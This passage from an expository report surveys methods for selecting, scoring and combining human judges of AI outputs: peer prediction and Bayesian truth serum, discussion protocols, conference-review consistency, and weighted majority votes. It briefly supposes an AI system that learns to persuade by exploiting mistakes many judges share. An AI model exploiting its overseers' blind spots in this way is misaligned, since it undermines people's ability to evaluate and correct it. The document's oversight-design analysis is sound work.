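| Finding breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosing melanoma from images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
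| Forecasting world events | 90 Good Judgment Project volunteers | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are somewhat inflated, because both measures use the same decisions. But Kurvers and colleagues also selected people by their similarity to others on one set of items and measured their accuracy on another. The people selected were substantially more accurate than average in all four tasks, and 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify them. Bad judges did not resemble one another as good judges did, because they went wrong in many different ways.

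Agreement between judges can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others. The guide *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an artificial example in which one observer answers "no" 80 percent of the time and another answers "no" every time without looking at the cases. They agree on 80 percent of cases. If most AI answers in a job are safe, a judge who approves all of them could likewise rank near the top. Correcting agreement for chance, as kappa does, removes this advantage.

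A harder problem is that the method rewards people for being right when most others are right too. Kurvers and colleagues found no positive relationship between similarity and accuracy on items that the majority got wrong. An organisation that chose judges this way would get people who are reliable on ordinary items, but it could lose the few who notice when most people are wrong. Those few may be the most valuable judges of AI arguments, because an AI system that learns to persuade will tend to find mistakes that many people make.

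Judges' confidence does not reliably show who is right. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired people artificially and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This method was more accurate than the better individual in the pair on questions that most people got right, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong, because confidence reflected how widely others shared an answer rather than whether it was correct.

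### Bayesian truth serum

Scores based on agreement can also change what people report. Suppose a judge finds an error in an AI system's proof and expects that only 30 percent of colleagues have noticed it. If the organisation pays for matching a randomly chosen colleague, the judge has a 30 percent chance of earning the payment by reporting the error and a 70 percent chance by pretending that the proof is sound. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that try to reward honest reports when nobody can check the answer. These rules still score judges against one another, but not by simply counting matches.

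Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each judge for a verdict and for a prediction of how many others will give each verdict. The score has two parts:

answer part = ln(actual share giving the judge's verdict / average predicted share)

prediction part = Σ actual share × ln(judge's predicted share / actual share)

The average in the answer part is a geometric mean, and the sum in the prediction part runs over all possible verdicts. The answer part is positive if a verdict is more common than people predicted. The prediction part is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

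Suppose 100 judges read the proof, and 30 report an error. Those 30 predict on average that 25 percent will report one, and the other 70 predict 12 percent. If everyone in each camp makes the same prediction, the geometric mean is about 15 percent for "error" and 84 percent for "no error". With equal weight on the two parts, the scores are:

| Verdict | Answer part | Prediction part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
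| Error | ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.696 | −0.006 | 0.690 |
| No error | ln(0.70 / 0.84) = −0.181 | −0.115 | −0.296 |

The judges in the minority do much better. If one of them had hidden the error, the answer part of that judge's score would have been about −0.18 instead of 0.70.

The rule relies on people taking what they notice as a sign of what others may have noticed. A judge who has noticed an error therefore expects the verdict "error" to be more common than people who haven't noticed it will predict. To that judge, the honest verdict is the one most likely to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that a judge's best strategy is then to answer honestly if the others do, but the proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have noticed. Later researchers designed versions for small groups.

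The same two questions can help find the correct answer. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" verdict, the one that is more common than people expect. Here that would be "error", even though most judges voted against it. Kurvers and colleagues mention this method as a possible remedy for items that the majority gets wrong. The method can fail, since a fashionable misconception may also be more common than people expect.

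### When everyone reports the same thing

A judge's best strategy is to report honestly if the other judges do, but they might all do better by coordinating on an easier strategy. If an organisation pays judges simply for agreeing with each other, they can all earn the maximum by always reporting "no error" without reading anything.

Bayesian truth serum reduces the reward for this but does not remove the temptation. If all the judges report "no error" and predict that everyone else will, both parts of the score are zero. When the two parts have equal weight, honest judges' scores also average zero, as they do in the table when each camp is weighted by its size. Reading proofs takes effort, so the judges as a group are better off if none of them do it. Giving the prediction part less weight makes the average honest score positive, but the gain may not be enough to make up for the effort of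 reading.

Later rules compare judges across many items and so do not need them to predict one another's verdicts. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, describe five:

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Correlated agreement | Measures how much more often two judges agree on the same item than they would by chance |
| Peer truth serum | Counts matches but gives more credit for matching on a rarer verdict |
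| Determinant mutual information | Measures how strongly two judges' verdicts are related on two separate sets of items and multiplies the results |
| Surrogate scoring rule | Scores a forecast against a stand-in for the true answer and corrects for the stand-in's error rates |
| Proxy scoring rule | Scores a forecast against an estimate of the true probability based on everyone's forecasts |

Correlated agreement shows why comparing items helps. In the simplest case, with two equally common verdicts,

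score = agreement on the same item − agreement expected by chance

Two honest judges with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 agree on 74 percent of items and would agree on 50 percent by chance, so they score the difference, 0.24. Two judges who always say "no error" agree on every item but would also do so by chance, so they score zero.

The surrogate scoring rule scores forecasters against a stand-in for the unknown answer, derived from other people's forecasts, and corrects for how often the stand-in is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a true claim a probability of 0.9. The Brier score would be 0.01 if the answer were known. If the stand-in is wrong 20 percent of the time, the corrected score is −0.257 when it is right and 1.077 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077, which is 0.01, the same as with the known answer. Individual scores vary widely, so the rule needs many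 items, and it also needs a good estimate of how often the stand-in is wrong.

These repairs work against judges who give the same verdict to everything, but not against judges who coordinate on an easy clue. Two judges who compare pairs of answers in random order and always choose the longer one will agree on every pair. Agreement by chance is 50 percent, so they score 0.5, more than twice the honest pair's score. The rules assume that judges' verdicts are related only through the true answer, but here they are also related through the length of the answers. A developer can vary or conceal the clues it knows about, but it will not know about all of them.

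Experiments with people have given mixed results. John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about their own misconduct and offered some of them an incentive based on Bayesian truth serum (*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, 2012). The incentive increased admissions, particularly of practices that respondents considered hard to defend. But these psychologists answered once, in private, and had little chance to learn how to exploit the scoring rule.

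Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) gave people that chance in *Trick or Treat*, an online experiment in which participants played a peer prediction game repeatedly. These participants learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, whereas most of those who played a version without peer prediction were consistently truthful. Judges who work for months under the same scoring rule are more like the participants who learned to coordinate than like the psychologists, so an organisation should be cautious about tying pay to such scores.

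### Picking out good forecasters

Peer prediction scores may still be useful for finding good judges, even if they are a risky basis for pay. Wang and colleagues calculated all five for the forecasters in 14 existing datasets: four from the Good Judgment Project, three from a later IARPA tournament called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven smaller ones from MIT. They left out people with fewer than 15 forecasts and used the outcomes only to evaluate the results.

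The scores identified better forecasters. The top 5 percent by peer score had an average Brier score of about 0.3 on the doubled scale, compared with about 0.45 for everyone. Wang and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the people placed in the top 30 percent by all five scores were truly in that group, twice the share expected from random selection. Mostly the same people ranked highly on all five scores, so an organisation's choice of score matters little.

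For each question, Wang and colleagues then averaged the forecasts of the participants with the highest peer scores, usually the top tenth of all participants but never fewer than ten people. The table compares this with averaging everyone's forecasts, and with a formula that pushes the crowd's forecast further from 50 percent. The table uses peer scores from determinant mutual information, which did slightly better overall than the other scoring methods.

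| Source of yes-or-no questions | Datasets | Average of everyone | Everyone, pushed away from 50% | Average of top people by peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 3 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| MIT | 7 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| All | 14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

In the Good Judgment Project, choosing people by peer score halved the error of the simple average, but the formula did too, without choosing anyone. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, choosing people made hardly any difference. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because each person had made fewer forecasts, about 28 to 37 on average. If so, the 20 to 30 decisions that Kurvers and colleagues found sufficient may be too few in some settings.

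Peer scores had their clearest advantage in the MIT data, where the majority was right on only 58 to 76 percent of questions. Pushing the crowd's forecast away from 50 percent backfired there because the crowd was so often wrong. But peer scores failed badly on one of the seven datasets, where the forecasters they selected had a Brier score of 0.54, compared with 0.47 for everyone and 0.50 for always forecasting 50 percent.

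None of the forecasters knew they would be scored this way, so they had no reason to adjust their forecasts to suit the rule. The results therefore show that the scores can identify good forecasters when nobody is trying to influence their scores, and an organisation that announced the scores might get worse results. Wang and colleagues also advise caution if forecasters discuss questions before answering, or if the "forecasters" are AI models trained on similar data, because their errors will then be related. An organisation that wants judges to confer can avoid the first problem by collecting everyone's verdict before the discussion and scoring only those verdicts.

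## Having judges review each other's reasoning

Peer review lets a judge explain an error that the others have missed, which scoring judges on agreement does not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests using it to train judges and to help several judges reach a better verdict together. But judges who see one another's views may adopt the most common one, and a panel of ten would then be little better than a single judge.

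The main procedures differ in what judges write down, who reads it and whether the final verdict is private.

| Procedure | What judges write | Who sees it, and when | Private final verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading opposing reasons | A verdict, and sometimes reasons | A later judge who gave a different verdict | Yes |
| Paired discussion | A verdict, often with reasons, then chat messages | A partner who disagrees, once both have given a verdict | No, partners can tell each other what they now think |
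| Peer grading | Marks and comments | The author of the work, after grading | Yes, graders don't see one another's marks |
| Delphi | Estimates, often with reasons | The whole group, in an anonymous summary between rounds | Yes |
| IDEA | Estimates and reasons | The whole group, without names, before a discussion | Yes |

### Reading an opposing argument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked online workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were tricky. Holding national office in a country counted as living there, for example, but working in a city did not. The first worker gave a verdict and explained it. Later workers who disagreed read that explanation and could then keep or change their verdict. The first to disagree also had to write an explanation before reading the opposing one, so that the system had an argument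 for each side.

In one experiment, 51 people gave only verdicts and were right 59 percent of the time. Another 116 people explained each verdict and then read an opposing argument. Their first verdicts were right 66 percent of the time and their final verdicts 71 percent, so more than half of the gain over the first group came before they read anyone else's argument. Having to give reasons may make people more careful, although the researchers could not rule out that the two groups attracted different kinds of worker.

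Drapeau and colleagues compared the full MicroTalk procedure with simpler ones on 20 difficult questions, with the same budget for each. MicroTalk got 84 percent right, a majority vote 58 percent, and a statistical method like Dawid and Skene's 64 percent. Paying for more independent verdicts didn't help, because most people were wrong about many of the questions. The 84 percent depended on keeping only the workers who wrote the most complex explanations. The correct answer to all 20 questions was also "yes", so anything that made people more likely to say "yes" would have looked like better judgment.

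### Discussing disputed items

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single argument with a live text chat. Workers first answered all the questions alone. The software then paired people who had given different answers and let them argue until one of them ended the chat, after which either could change their answer. Before starting, workers had to pass a quiz on the rules and practise recognising a good justification. Each rule had a short name, which made it easy to cite in an argument.

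Discussion raised average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on questions about where people had lived, while reading opposing arguments raised it by 6.8 points on mostly the same questions. On word puzzles with about seven to ten possible answers each, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. However, the puzzle experiment had only 12 participants, and the researchers had chosen seven puzzles in which they could refute every wrong answer, so this result is close to the best case for discussion.

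The average discussion took 225 seconds of paid time, while reading an argument and reconsidering took 14 seconds. An organisation can limit the cost by having judges discuss only the items they disagree on. If two judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 items, discussing those takes about 12.5 hours, while discussing all 1,000 would take more than 60. But the judges will then never discuss an item on which they both make the same mistake.

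Taking part in discussions has not been shown to make judges more accurate on new questions. On new questions about where people had lived, participants who had taken part in discussions were right 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for those who had seen no arguments. The difference was not statistically significant, and each participant answered only four of these questions.

Schaekermann (2018) criticises earlier research on crowd discussion for mostly assuming that every disagreement could be resolved. Some disagreements can't be resolved because the guidelines are ambiguous or the judges have different values. Pairs of judges should therefore be able to record that they still disagree and why. The organisation can also use these records to find guidelines that need rewriting.

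### Peer grading

In peer grading, people mark one another's work without discussing it. Judges could grade one another's written explanations this way. The largest early study, *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013), analysed 63,199 grades from two online design courses with about 7,200 students. Before grading, students had to assess a practice submission correctly. Each student then marked five anonymous submissions using a scoring guide. Staff had also graded one of the five, but students didn't know this. Each submission that staff hadn't graded received grades from four classmates, and its final grade was the median.

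Piech and colleagues tried to improve on the median by modelling each grader:

observed grade = true score + grader's bias + random error

Suppose a submission receives grades of 78, 80, 82 and 70, so the median is 79. If the first three graders usually mark 8, 6 and 10 points too high and the fourth is unbiased, the corrected grades are 70, 74, 72 and 70, which average 71.5. The model also estimates each grader's reliability, meaning how small their random errors are, and gives reliable graders more weight.

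Five grades are not much evidence of bias, so the model treats graders as less biased than their raw averages suggest. If the true scores were known and random errors were about the same size for everyone, the rule would be

estimated bias = n / (n + k) × average difference from the true scores

Here n is the number of grades someone has given, and k is the variance of the random errors divided by the variance of bias across graders. If k is 2 and a grader has marked five submissions an average of seven points too high, the model estimates that the grader is five points too generous. Nobody knows the true scores, so the model estimates them together with the biases, much as Dawid and Skene's model estimates true answers together with error rates.

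The best model reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) from 7.95 to 5.30 points in the first course and from 6.43 to 4.73 in the second. Correcting for bias accounted for about 95 percent of the improvement. Estimating reliability added very little, and simulations suggested that it would help noticeably only if students graded more than ten submissions each.

However, Piech and colleagues used the average of about 160 student grades, not the staff's grade, as the true score. The model learned to predict the average grade a large group of students would give, so any bias the students all shared would not have counted as error. An earlier analysis of the first course estimated that 43 percent of submissions received a grade more than ten points away from the staff's.

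The method also doesn't work everywhere. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) found that such models did no better than simple baselines, perhaps because the graders in that course were more erratic than biased. An organisation should therefore find out whether its judges are mainly erratic or mainly biased before it adopts such a model.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a group without the pressure of a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts answer again, sometimes for several rounds. The experts can't tell which opinion belongs to the most senior person, but they also can't question each other directly.

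In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants discuss their estimates before revising them. They first research the question and give private estimates with reasons. For a probability, they state the lowest plausible value, the highest, and then a best estimate. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names and asks for the reasons behind high and low ones. Participants don't have to reach a consensus. They each make a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

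For example, four judges might estimate the probability that an AI summary of a court ruling is accurate at 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.20, an average of 0.61. In the discussion, the judge who said 0.20 explains that the summary relies on a passage from the dissenting opinion. The others check the ruling and confirm this. The four judges' second estimates are 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.15, an average of about 0.28. Averaging only the first estimates would have hidden the error that one judge had noticed.

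In one study, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, discussed them, and then made a second estimate. The study reported that discussion removed ambiguities in the questions and improved both individual and group estimates. Some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think before the second estimate.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) dealt with that problem in a much larger experiment. At a public event, 5,180 people each wrote down estimates for eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again on their own. For the questions that groups had discussed, the average error of individuals fell by 31 percent. For the others, the error of the averaged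 estimates fell by less than 3 percent, so second thoughts alone explain very little of the improvement.

Averaging four groups' answers gave 49 percent less error than averaging 1,400 people's initial estimates, because the discussions reduced bias, which averaging alone can't remove. None of seven simple rules for combining the initial estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, matched the groups' accuracy. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants most often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together.

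In Navajas and colleagues' study, discussion made answers within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups. Averaging people from different groups therefore gave 26 percent less error than averaging the same number of people from fewer groups. For an organisation with 20 judges, this favours four separate groups of five over one large meeting. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which tested deliberation among judges of AI debates, used groups of three or four to keep the procedure practical. Navajas and colleagues' evidence comes from only four discussed questions, all about quantities people can estimate from what they know, so it may not apply to reading a long technical argument.

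### How far expert reviewers disagree

Scientific conferences also combine written reviews with discussion. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, several reviewers separately score a paper and explain their scores. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers secretly sent 10 percent of the papers to two separate committees in 2021.

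The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced 35 percent disagreement, so kappa is about 0.34. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. A smaller experiment in 2014 had similar results. The 23 percent figure slightly understates the disagreement because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27 percent.

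Discussion and author replies barely increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores rose from 0.575 for the initial reviews to 0.586 for the final ones. The two committees also reached unanimous but opposite decisions on 24 papers. Unanimity within a group that has talked is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between people who haven't.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) attributes the inconsistency in 2014 to subjective differences between reviewers. If reviewers value different things in a paper, more discussion won't reveal which of them is right. But some of the disagreements in 2021 were about facts, such as when one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. In those cases, the committees could have benefited more from exchanging written reviews than from longer internal discussions.

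It is better for judges to exchange their reasoning before anyone decides. In one case, two committees reviewed the same papers, and once the decisions were out, the organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. Only 7 percent of the responses said that the other committee had been right. In 45 percent, the reviewers stood by their own decision, and in 48 percent they called the paper borderline.

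### What comments on a review change

Reviewers can also receive comments on their own reviews. At ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference, an AI system checked reviews for vague criticism, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. A reviewer who had called a paper "not novel" might receive a request to name the earlier work, and one who had asked a question might receive a pointer to the section that already answered it. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see these comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

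In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive comments from an LLM. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Reviews selected for comments grew by 21 words on average and the others by 7. Reviewers who made changes after receiving comments lengthened their reviews by an average of 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

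The experiment shows that comments can make people explain themselves better. We don't know whether their verdicts became more accurate, because there are no known correct verdicts on a paper's merit to compare them with. Unlike discussion, the method could prompt reviewers for better reasons without telling them what other people thought, because the AI system didn't see the reviewers' scores and wasn't meant to add criticisms of its own. An organisation could use it before judges see one another's verdicts.

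### When discussion helps and when it misleads

If five judges discuss an item until they all agree, the result depends on how many correct judges it takes to convince the others. The table assumes that the judges' initial verdicts are independent.

| Each judge's chance of being right alone | Panel right if the majority always prevails | Panel right if two correct judges can convince the rest | Panel right if one correct judge can convince the rest |
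|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 47% | 83% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% | 99% |

Discussion helps most on the hard items in the top row, where a vote usually fails but at least one judge probably has the right answer. The panel ends up unanimous whichever process is at work, so an organisation can tell the processes apart only by comparing judges' verdicts on gold questions before and after discussion.

A judge who alone has the right answer is more likely to convince the others if they can check the reason for it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a worker could point to the rule that a partner had overlooked. If a judge merely feels that an argument is suspicious, the others have nothing to check and will probably stick with the majority.

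The last two columns also assume that bad arguments never persuade judges to abandon a correct answer. In an early version of MicroTalk, Drapeau and colleagues found that bad arguments persuaded almost as many people to abandon a correct answer as good arguments persuaded to correct a wrong one. Showing people arguments for both sides before they gave a first verdict did not help. These results are a reason for caution about debate, although the arguments were short and the debaters could not answer each other.

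It also matters whether judges see each other's reasons or only their verdicts. Navajas and colleagues note that much of the evidence that social influence harms crowds comes from experiments in which people saw others' answers but could not discuss them. Seeing only answers can also help, as it did for solo forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. The safest arrangement is probably to collect private verdicts, show judges the reasons on each side without saying how many judges support them, and then collect private verdicts again.

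### Do good judges give better reasons?

If good judges wrote recognisably better reasons, an organisation could identify them without gold questions. Drapeau and colleagues tested this by scoring the explanations people wrote for five practice questions with a readability formula, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text. People whose explanations were more complex than the median for at least four of the five questions were right 78 percent of the time after reading opposing arguments, compared with 71 percent for everyone. Before reading those arguments, they were right only 63 percent of the time, no better than average. Complex writing seemed to predict how well people responded to arguments, but not how well they judged alone.

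That finding looks fragile. The researchers had already tried two other measures. Law school admission questions gave inconsistent results, and the length of explanations worked, but they doubted it would work for other tasks. Trying several measures makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. When Chen and colleagues tried the readability filter in pilot experiments, it had little effect and excluded many workers.

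Individual explanations can be very misleading. One of MicroTalk's questions was whether a sentence about the United States, Bush and "his secretary of state" showed that Bush had lived in the country. One of the most accurate workers argued ingeniously for the wrong answer, suggesting that Bush might have led a different country, while one of the least accurate wrote "He was president", which is correct and is all the rule requires.

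Comment length and grading time are not much better guides. In Piech and colleagues' courses, longer comments tended to accompany grades that were too low, perhaps because students had more to say about weaknesses than strengths. Students who graded very quickly were unreliable and slightly too generous. Reliability peaked at around 20 minutes on most assignments, and students who took much longer were less reliable, possibly because they had trouble understanding the work. Very short grading times are therefore a useful warning sign, but taking longer isn't evidence that a student graded more carefully.

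There is little evidence that peers can recognise good reasoning. In an experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, people read opposing arguments written either by other workers or by the researchers. They changed their answers 20 percent of the time after reading a worker's argument and 46 percent of the time after reading a researcher's, but about the same share of changes led to the correct answer. Final accuracy was 80 percent with the researchers' arguments and 71 percent with the workers', a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Better writing clearly made the arguments more persuasive, but did not clearly make people more selective about which ones to accept. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, specialists' ratings of one another were only weakly related to accuracy.

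AI writing tools make style an even worse guide. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6 percent of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used language models to help draft their reviews, and their own experiment shows that software can easily make a review longer and clearer. An organisation that rewarded polished explanations might mostly reward the use of these tools.

A better measure might be whether an explanation identifies a specific fact or step that someone else can check. To test this, an organisation could have judges explain their verdicts on gold questions and ask other judges, who don't know the answers, to rate the explanations. It could then compare each writer's average rating with their accuracy on a separate set of gold questions. Separate questions matter because raters may give high marks to explanations that support the verdict they favour.

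## Combining judgments with unequal weights

An organisation often has several verdicts on the same item and needs a single answer. The simplest method is to give every judge equal weight, by taking a majority vote or an average. If some judges are much better than others, giving them more weight can improve the answer considerably. But the organisation has to know which judges are better, and it can easily pick the wrong ones if it relies on a short test.

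### The jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, give yes-or-no verdicts independently, and each is right with probability p. Then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If each judge's probability of being right, p, is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent. When each judge is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time on a panel of five and 98 percent on a panel of 25. If p is below one half, every extra pair of judges makes the majority less accurate.

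The theorem assumes that all the judges are equally accurate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that no other voting rule can do better than a majority in that case. In 1982, Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best rule for judges of unequal accuracy.

### Log-odds weights

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone votes. A judge with accuracy p says "yes". That verdict has probability p if the true answer is yes and 1 − p if it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by p / (1 − p). A "no" from the same judge divides the odds by the same amount. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the organisation can multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

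log-odds of yes = total weight of judges who say yes − total weight of judges who say no

weight of a judge = ln(p / (1 − p))

The side with the larger total weight is more likely to be correct, so a rule that always picks that side is right at least as often as any other.

| Judge's accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

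A judge who guesses gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40 percent of the time gets −0.41, because the opposite of their verdict is useful evidence.

The formula needs small changes in other situations. If only 10 percent of AI answers are harmful, the organisation should add ln(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.20, to the total for "harmful", which is like adding a judge with 90 percent accuracy who votes "safe". If an item has K possible verdicts and the wrong ones are equally likely to be chosen, the weight becomes ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). A judge who is right 40 percent of the time then has a positive weight on items with four options, because guessing would be right only 25 percent of the time.

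Now take a panel with one judge at 90 percent and four at 60 percent. The four together weigh 1.62, less than the best judge's 2.20, so the weighted vote always follows the best judge and is right 90 percent of the time. A majority vote is right only 78.6 percent of the time:

0.9 × P(at least 2 of the other 4 are right) + 0.1 × P(at least 3 of the other 4 are right) = 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786

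It would take about 40 independent judges at 60 percent to match the best judge by majority vote.

### When the best judge was only lucky

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that the log-odds rule is optimal when it uses judges' true accuracies, but an organisation has only estimates. Suppose the best judge in the example got 9 out of 10 on a test but is really right 70 percent of the time. A judge with 70 percent accuracy has a 15 percent chance of scoring 9 or better. The weights still let this judge overrule the other four, so the panel is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for a majority vote.

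The break-even point is where the best judge's true accuracy p equals the majority's:

p = 0.821p + 0.475(1 − p), which gives p = 0.726

The judge who scored 90 percent therefore only needs to be right more than 72.6 percent of the time for the weights to improve the panel's accuracy. The possible gain in this example is also much larger than the possible loss, partly because the other judges are so weak. If all five judges were really right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote would be right 84 percent of the time, and following the judge who scored 90 percent would lower the panel's accuracy by 14 points.

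The formula also gives infinite weight to a judge who scores 10 out of 10 on the test, so nobody else's verdict counts.

### Shrinking the weights

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive a weight that allows for luck. If a judge got k of m test items right, then

weight = ln((α + k) / (β + m − k))

Here α and β describe what the organisation knew about its judges before the test. They work like α correct answers and β wrong ones added to each judge's record. If accuracy in the pool averages 70 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, suitable values are α = 14 and β = 6. If judges' true accuracies follow the beta distribution with parameters α and β, and their errors are independent, no other way of using the test scores gives a more accurate vote.

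Suppose the best judge got 18 out of 20 and the other four got 12 each. The formula treats the best judge as having 32 right and 8 wrong, an accuracy of 80 percent and a weight of 1.39. It treats the others as having 26 right and 14 wrong, an accuracy of 65 percent and a weight of 0.62. The best judge can no longer overrule all four colleagues but wins with the support of one of them. The table shows the panel's accuracy if the other four are really right 60 percent of the time.

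| Method | Best judge is really right 90% of the time | Best judge is really right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Weights from raw scores | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Shrunken weights | 89.0% | 72.1% |

Shrinking loses one point if the score was genuine and gains about two if it was due to luck. It beats the majority vote in both cases.

The less the judges differ, the more the organisation should shrink their estimated accuracies toward the group average. In the candidate pool from the screening example, where half the judges are right 75 percent of the time and half 65 percent, a score of 18 out of 20 implies a true accuracy of about 74 percent and a score of 12 about 68 percent. With those estimates, the best judge and one supporter still lose to the other three, so the weighted vote always matches the majority vote. A 20-item test doesn't justify weighting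 such similar judges differently.

Berend and Kontorovich also simulated panels of five judges. With very few test items per judge, log-odds weights calculated from raw scores did worse than a cruder weight, the score minus one half, and shrunken weights did better than both. In a setup designed to exaggerate the weakness of the crude weight, raw log-odds weights performed best once there were about 13 items per judge. In another setup, with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, raw log-odds weights needed about 60 items per judge to overtake the crude weight and never overtook the shrunken weights. Real judges rarely vary this much, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

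Some schemes give judges only mildly different weights from the start. To measure how strongly judges agreed about a pair of AI answers, Huang and colleagues weighted each judge in proportion to an estimated reliability score. A judge with a score of 0.8 counted 1.6 times as much as one with 0.5, whereas the log-odds formula for three possible verdicts would make the ratio three to one. In the Llama experiment, the win rate rose by 2.9 points with this step and by 1.7 points without it, so more than half of the gain came from the Dawid and Skene verdicts and from dropping the pairs that the model classed as ties.

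### Shared errors

Log-odds weights can also fail when the accuracy estimates are perfect, if the judges' errors are not independent. Suppose a panel has one judge who is right 80 percent of the time and three who are right 70 percent of the time but always give the same verdict, perhaps because they learned the same rule. The three have a combined weight of 2.54 against the better judge's 1.39, so they always win and the panel is right 70 percent of the time. Treating the three as one judge would raise the panel's accuracy to 80 percent.

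Shared errors also make a panel look more certain than it should be. If five independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time all say "yes", the odds of yes are (0.7 / 0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1. If they are all repeating one opinion, the odds are only 7 to 3.

For averages, a standard formula converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

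where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors and all the judges are about equally noisy. If ρ is 0.1, ten judges are worth about five and a hundred are worth about nine. However many judges the organisation adds, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case.

Correlations among real experts can be much higher. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts estimated quantities from their own fields. He recorded where the true value fell within each expert's range of estimates and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. At that level, a panel of ten is equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts, and no panel can be equivalent to more than 2.6. These experts had similar training and read the same research, so judges recruited from different backgrounds may be more independent. Panels whose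 experts disagreed more about whether to aim high or low had better-calibrated members, but their average estimates tended to be further from the truth, so disagreement was not a reliable sign of a good panel.

Majority votes have a similar limit. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time. On 30 percent of items they all make the same choice, and on the rest they err independently, so the correlation between their errors is 0.3. A majority vote of five judges is then right 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent if all their errors were independent. With 25 judges, it is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent. Adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 91 percent, because the panel is no more accurate than one judge on the items where they all make the same choice.

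An organisation with gold questions can check directly whether two judges are wrong on the same questions more often than expected by chance. If they are, it should reduce their combined weight or put them on different panels. It can measure this overlap more reliably for groups, such as everyone with the same trainer, than for every pair of judges, because most pairs will have answered few of the same gold questions.

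### Cooke's classical model

Many judgments are quantities rather than verdicts, such as how many of 1,000 AI answers contain a serious error. Roger Cooke developed a method for combining such estimates in the 1980s, which he calls the classical model. It weights experts by how well they describe their own uncertainty. Governments and companies have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning.

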